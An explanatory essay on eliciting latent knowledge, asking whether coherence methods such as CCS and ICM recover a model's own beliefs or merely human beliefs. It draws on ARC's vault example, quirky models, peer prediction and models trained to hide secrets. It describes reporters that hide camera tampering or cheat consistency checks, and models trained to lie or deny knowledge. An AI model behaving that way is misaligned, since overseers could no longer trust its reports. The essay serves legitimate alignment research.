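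Their own tests used bootstrapping instead of the slower ICM, and left out methods that fine-tune the model, more sophisticated consistency rules, and AI systems that might deliberately interfere with the methods. Most of the results also come from an 8-billion-parameter model, so they don't show how much the results would improve with larger models. A developer might reduce imbalance by using the model's rough first answers to select a more even training set, but those answers could themselves follow a salient feature.

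Wen, the first author of the ICM paper, argues in an online comment that methods with little or no supervision "definitely have the potential to scale to the superhuman regime". He adds that for some tasks beyond human ability, researchers can find other ways to get objective answers. In a small example of this, the bloggers' own records of their gender supplied the answers. But the comparisons in that experiment were balanced and each had an answer, so it didn't test how the methods perform when comparisons are unbalanced or have no answer.

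## Can coherence separate what a model believes from what humans believe?

A search for coherent answers might find what humans believe instead of the model's own best information about the world, because a language model has to represent human beliefs to predict human text. Comparing a probe's answers with a fact-checker's would reveal that it tracks political leaning instead of accuracy. A probe that tracks human beliefs is much harder to catch, because people label the benchmarks and most of their labels are correct.

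### The vault and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People choose the actions whose predicted video looks best. Some of these actions keep thieves out, but others might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must have worked out what will happen to predict the video, but people see only the video.

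The researchers want to train a *reporter*, an extra part that uses the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as "is the diamond still on the pedestal?". They can train it only on situations that people understand well enough to label. Two very different reporters would do equally well in those situations:

- The **direct translator** puts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the translator looks up where the diamond is.
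- The **human simulator** takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief takes the diamond and fakes the video | Diamond | Yes | No |

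If people mistakenly label a faked video "safe", training on that label favours the human simulator, which copies the mistake. Coherence methods avoid this problem by not using labels. But the negation rule can't separate the two reporters, because both satisfy it. A human simulator that answers "yes" to "is the diamond there?" also answers "no" to "is the diamond gone?".

### Can consistency checks expose a human simulator?

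Christiano and colleagues considered comparing a reporter's answers across many situations. Two almost identical plans might both involve tampering that is visible in one video but hidden in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only when it is visible looks suspicious, even if each answer seems reasonable by itself.

They also give a statistical example. Suppose a harmless-looking action, such as repeatedly reading one memory location, helps corrupt the camera. The predictor calculates that after this action there is a 49% chance of tampering and an unrelated 1% chance that the vault stops the thief, so the camera shows the diamond about half the time. A person who doesn't understand the action gives each event a 1% chance. When the diamond appears on video, either event would explain it, so this person considers them about equally likely and hardly ever concludes that both happened.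 The table shows each reporter's answers, averaged over many runs.

| Reporter | Tampering | Thief stopped | Both | Both, if the events were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | under 1% | 6% |

The human simulator treats two unrelated events as alternatives. Someone who knew they were unrelated could notice this pattern and penalise it.

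But a reporter could learn to pass this check too. It could start with the human simulator's answers and change some of them to remove the pattern, while leaving the predicted video the same. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. They hope that cheating might take more computation than honesty, since a false story has to hold together across a huge number of possible situations.

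This hope weakens as the predictor grows. Translation becomes harder if the predictor represents the world as atoms rather than diamonds and thieves, while simulating a person stays about as hard as before. To cheat, a reporter also needs information about where human expectations are wrong. It might get this from a model only twice as large as the human's model of the world, even if the full predictor is a trillion times as large.

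The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers vary more. The direct translator distinguishes between situations that look the same on camera, so it should do well. But a bad reporter could give varied, confident and perfectly consistent answers by randomly picking one possible world that fits the video and answering every question as if that world were real.

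Christiano and colleagues were most excited about asking *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. The direct translator's answers are consistent because they describe the one world that the predictor tracks, while the human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that explains the video. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet define such a reason precisely. In practice, they would train several different reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering.

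### Are human beliefs coherent enough to pass?

People contradict themselves, so consistency checks might rule out a feature that copies human beliefs. A group's majority views can also be inconsistent even if each member's views are consistent. Suppose three jurors consider whether the defendant was at the scene and whether the knife was his. The first juror accepts both claims, the second accepts only that he was at the scene, and the third accepts only that the knife was his. Two of the three then accept each claim, but two of the three also deny that both are true.

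| | He was there | The knife was his | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cal | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts each claim but rejects their conjunction. A feature that represented the majority's verdicts would therefore break the rule for conjunctions but still satisfy the negation rule, the only one CCS uses.

A feature that represented the *share* of jurors who accept each claim would pass both rules. The shares are two-thirds, two-thirds and one-third, which are possible probabilities for two claims and their conjunction. More generally, if each person's probabilities are coherent, the average of those probabilities is coherent too. A model that represents how common each belief is may therefore represent human opinion more coherently than a typical person does.

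Stricter rules also don't exclude the beliefs of an idealised expert. The human simulator in the vault example draws the best conclusions a person could draw from the video, without a real guard's lapses of memory and logic. An expert who trusts the camera will say the diamond is on the pedestal, the lock held and the thief left with nothing, and these answers support one another. Adding rules could steer a method away from the beliefs of ordinary people and towards those of such an expert. This would often make the answers more accurate, but not where the expert is wrong.

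### Burns's reply

In *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns argues that a model's own beliefs can still be found. He accepts that CCS might find what a human would say, and that his experiments don't show otherwise. He guesses that the models of 2022 represented little more than what a human would say is true. His argument is about future models that know more than people and don't actively hide what they represent.

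Burns argues that such a model will represent whether a statement is true. Given a prompt of very hard questions, each followed by its correct answer, a good text predictor should answer the next one correctly too if it can. Representing truth would therefore help the model predict text. But nobody can write this prompt for questions that no human can answer, and little training text is reliably right about them. Burns thinks developers could solve this by changing the prompt or the training. He also worries that a model might represent a fact without connecting it to sentences, much as MuZero, a game-playing system, represents concepts from games but has no language for them.

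Burns next argues that few other features will behave like truth. On this view, it is useful for a model to represent whether a typical claim is true and whether people would believe it, but rarely whether Bill Gates would. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because they expect capable models to represent very many characters, some better informed than any human. One might be an AI system nearly identical to the model but wrong about the point in question. A feature representing what that character believes could pass every consistency check.

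Nobody has counted these features, and the evidence for simulated beliefs is limited. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS could track the views of a character, Alice, when the prompt described them. But when they looked for the beliefs of political groups that the prompt didn't mention, they mostly found inconsistent and inaccurate probes. CCS could therefore plausibly find a simulated character's beliefs instead of the model's own, but researchers have shown this only when the prompt mentioned the character.

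Burns suggests listing the candidates by finding one feature with a low CCS loss, then another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. If the model's own belief is on the list, choosing it takes little information. He expects to need one to three *bits*, or answers to yes-no questions, which is enough to choose among two to eight candidates. He thinks that even ten bits, for 1,024 candidates, would not be very different. The number of bits does grow slowly with the number of candidates, since 20 bits are enough to pick one out of a million.

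Making the list of candidate features may be harder. Truth and human belief agree on most questions, so they are strongly correlated. If they agree on 95% of a balanced set of yes-no questions, their correlation is 0.9. A search that found human belief and then required the next feature to be uncorrelated with it would miss the truth. The search would have to use mainly questions on which the two differ, which someone would have to identify. Schouten and Bloem's ranking of directions shows that a list can contain a useful feature in second place, but they needed labels to recognise it.

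Burns's last step is to choose from the list without using labels. He proposes using questions that no human can answer, an idea he credits to Beth Barnes. On these questions, the feature for human belief should assign about 50% each to "true" and "false", while the feature for the model's own belief should be confident in one of them. The confidence term in the CCS loss already favors confident features.

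Choosing the more confident feature works only when people recognise that they don't know the answer. In the vault example, someone watching the faked video is sure that the diamond is safe, so both features are confident. People are also confident about popular misconceptions. A simulated character can be confident about anything, so this method could favour an overconfident pundit's beliefs over those of a model that is rightly unsure.

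Burns considers one such character, a misaligned AI system that sometimes lies. If the list contains both the model's beliefs and what this character would say, the character lies exactly when the two disagree. He suggests that lying deliberately requires keeping track of the lies, so the disagreements should be easier to predict from the activations behind the liar's answers than from those behind the honest ones. Even if this test works for liars, it would not identify an idealised expert who is sincerely mistaken, because that expert has no lies to track.

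### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors so they could test whether a probe can find the truth when a model's output is wrong. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a wrong rule when it contained Bob. With Bob in the prompt, a model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 23 + 14 = 47, and it judges reviews by looking for positive words instead of by their overall tone.

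The researchers made 96 of these models from eight base models and 12 datasets. Their hardest test was to fit a probe on Alice's easiest questions and apply it to Bob's hardest ones. They measured the share of the performance gap that the probe recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The floor, 0.53, came from a probe trained on Bob's prompts to give Bob's answers. The ceiling, 0.87, came from a probe trained on Alice's prompts with correct labels. A probe that scores 0.70 recovers half the gap between them.

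| Probe | Fitted on | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels, using contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Principal component | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Principal component | All questions | 36% |
| CCS | All questions | 15% |

The best probe recovered 89% of the gap on questions no harder than those used to train it. The activations for Bob's prompts contained almost as much information about the correct answers as those for Alice's, so the models still represented the right answers even when they gave wrong ones. Probes on the middle layers found the right answers most reliably, while probes on later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers instead.

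CCS did worse when Mallen and colleagues used it as its inventors intended, without labels on all the questions. It recovered only 15% of the gap, even though they used Alice's answers to choose which end of the scale meant "true". They conclude that CCS gains nothing directly from being unsupervised. But a CCS probe that worked well on Alice's easy questions usually also worked on Bob's hard ones, whereas probes trained with labels were less predictable.

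Bob's beliefs are also easier to rule out than human beliefs, because a few consistency checks would expose his errors. By his rule, 1 + 1 = 3 and 3 + 20 = 33, but 1 + 20 = 31 and 1 + 31 = 42. His sum of 1, 1 and 20 therefore depends on which pair he adds first. A checker could detect this inconsistency without knowing any of the correct sums.

The experiment separates truth from the model's output but not from human belief. Humans know all the correct answers, so a probe for "what a well-informed person would say" could have recovered as much of the gap as a probe for truth.

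*MechELK* (2026) has the same limitation. It looks for features that store knowledge, tests whether they affect the model's behaviour, and then uses them to elicit the answer. The paper reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's output was incorrect or evasive. Scoring an output as incorrect requires a known answer, so in those cases the method could have found an expert's belief rather than the model's. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second personality inside the model to report on its internal states. It could also learn to report what its trainers expect, as the vault's reporter could.

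Tests on common misconceptions are more relevant, because popular belief differs from the truth on many of the questions. Laurito and colleagues' CCS probes did better on such questions when the prompt introduced a careful professor. The probes may have switched from tracking an ordinary person's beliefs to tracking the professor's, though the prompt may also have made the task clearer. Even a perfect score would not show whether a probe had found the model's own beliefs or those of human experts, since the benchmark's correct answers are the ones that experts believe.

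### When the majority is wrong

People's answers sometimes contain enough information to correct a popular mistake. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted.

Students at MIT were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but only about a third of the students answered "no". On average, they had predicted that 23% would, according to *The First Derivative of the Wisdom of Crowds* (2019). Because "no" was more popular than the students had predicted, the "surprisingly popular" rule chose it, even though the majority had answered "yes".

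The rule works here because the two groups expected different answers from everyone else. In a summary of the paper by Sasahara, students who said "yes" expected almost everyone to agree, while those who said "no" expected to be in the minority. Someone who knows about Harrisburg can usually guess that others will choose the big, famous city.

Suppose everyone knows that 33% of people would say "no" if that were the right answer, and 10% would say it if "yes" were right. People who are unsure which is right will predict a figure between the two, so the average prediction will also be between 10% and 33%. If "no" is right, more people say it than the group predicted, and if "yes" is right, fewer do. So comparing votes with predictions reveals the right answer even if most people are wrong.

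Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule gives the best answer under assumptions about how people vote and predict. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, according to MIT News. But the rule can fail when people predict badly. If 10% of a population believes that a moon landing was faked and people on average predict 5%, the conspiracy theory is surprisingly popular, so the rule selects it. The rule also can't find an answer that nobody in the group has any evidence for. It can separate an informed minority's belief from the majority's, but it can't separate what a model knows from everything that people know.

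### Peer prediction with language models

The surprisingly popular rule grew out of *peer prediction*, a family of methods that reward people for answers that carry information about other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models. Several models answer a question, and another model, called the expert, tries to predict one answer $A_t$ from another answer $A_s$. The model that gave $A_s$ earns

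$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t).$$

This reward resembles mutual predictability but subtracts how predictable the answer already was. If conditioning on $A_s$ raises the probability of $A_t$ from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is about 1.10. If the expert already gave $A_t$ a probability of 0.95, the reward can't exceed about 0.05. Mutual predictability alone would therefore reward labelling every claim "true", but with the subtraction this strategy receives little reward.

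The method relies on the same asymmetry as the Philadelphia question. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess which mistakes others will make, but someone who makes a mistake has more trouble predicting the right answer.

Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, which restored most of the lost accuracy. Using the predictions of an expert with only 135 million parameters worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. The method got better at detecting deception as the gap in size between the expert and the other models grew. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an honest answer helps a weak expert more because it can't solve the problem alone.

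Qiu and colleagues also prove that if all the models start with the same probabilities, honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by lying while the others are honest. But "honest" here means reporting what the model believes, so if every model has learned the same misconception, they can all report it honestly.

False answers can also score higher than true ones when enough models agree on them. In one experiment with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half the participants were deceptive. A smaller expert was less affected, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. A misconception that every model learned from human text could have the same effect as a deceptive majority, even if no model was deceptive.

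The results by subject are consistent with this concern. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 for mathematics and 0.75 for physics, but 0.02 for humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Popular misconceptions are probably more common in general knowledge than in mathematics, which could partly explain the gap, but the researchers suggest more broadly that models' starting assumptions differ more outside the sciences.

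*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses an older method by Prelec, the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, as a training reward. An answer $k$ earns an information score of

$$\log \frac{x_k}{\bar{y}_k},$$

where $x_k$ is the share of respondents who give the answer and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of their predictions of that share. Using 23% as a rough value for the predictions in the Philadelphia example, "no" earns about 0.36 and "yes" loses about 0.14.

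According to the paper, two conditions weaken the reward for honesty. If everyone already knows how common each answer is, no answer can be surprisingly popular. A model trained on enough surveys might predict these frequencies accurately. The reward also weakens when respondents give the same answer for different reasons, which can easily happen when language models reach the same conclusion through different chains of reasoning.

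### An experiment that could tell them apart

Accuracy on a human-labelled benchmark can't show whether a method has found truth or human belief, because both predict the same answers wherever the labels are right. A method that tracks human belief scores higher on the questions where the labels are wrong. If annotators share a misconception about 50 of 1,000 questions, a probe for their beliefs scores 100% and a probe for the truth scores 95%.

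Testing this requires questions that people confidently get wrong, that the model has the information to answer correctly, and whose true answers are recorded independently of human judgment. The blog posts in Wen and colleagues' experiment partly meet these conditions, since the bloggers had reported their own gender. A model trained on ICM's labels identified gender much better than human readers did, so the labels can't simply have copied the readers' guesses. But the model's training data probably included many other authors who mentioned their gender, so the model outperformed one group of readers by drawing on what other people had written. It also did nearly as well without ICM.

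Forecasts offer another test because later events show which answers were right. Researchers could fit a probe before the events and then look only at questions where it disagreed with human forecasters. The test would be informative only if the model had better evidence than the forecasters on some of those questions.

A simulated vault containing a diamond would give researchers more control. They could train a model to predict sensor readings, camera images and the written reports of a guard who sees only those images and reasons perfectly from them. The simulator would record the diamond's position, and the researchers would first use these records to check that the model's activations contained that information. They would then fit a coherence method without the records and examine its output only in cases where a thief had faked the camera images. In these cases, the method would label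 the diamond "safe" if it had found the guard's beliefs and "stolen" if it had found the truth.

Researchers already plant knowledge in language models in a similar way. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to reveal the secret was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue. To test coherence methods, researchers would also have to train the model on a false account as consistent as the true one.

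They could then vary how often the false account appeared in the training text. If the method's answers matched the guard's reports when those reports were common and the sensor readings when they were rare, the prominence of each account would determine the result, since both accounts were coherent throughout.
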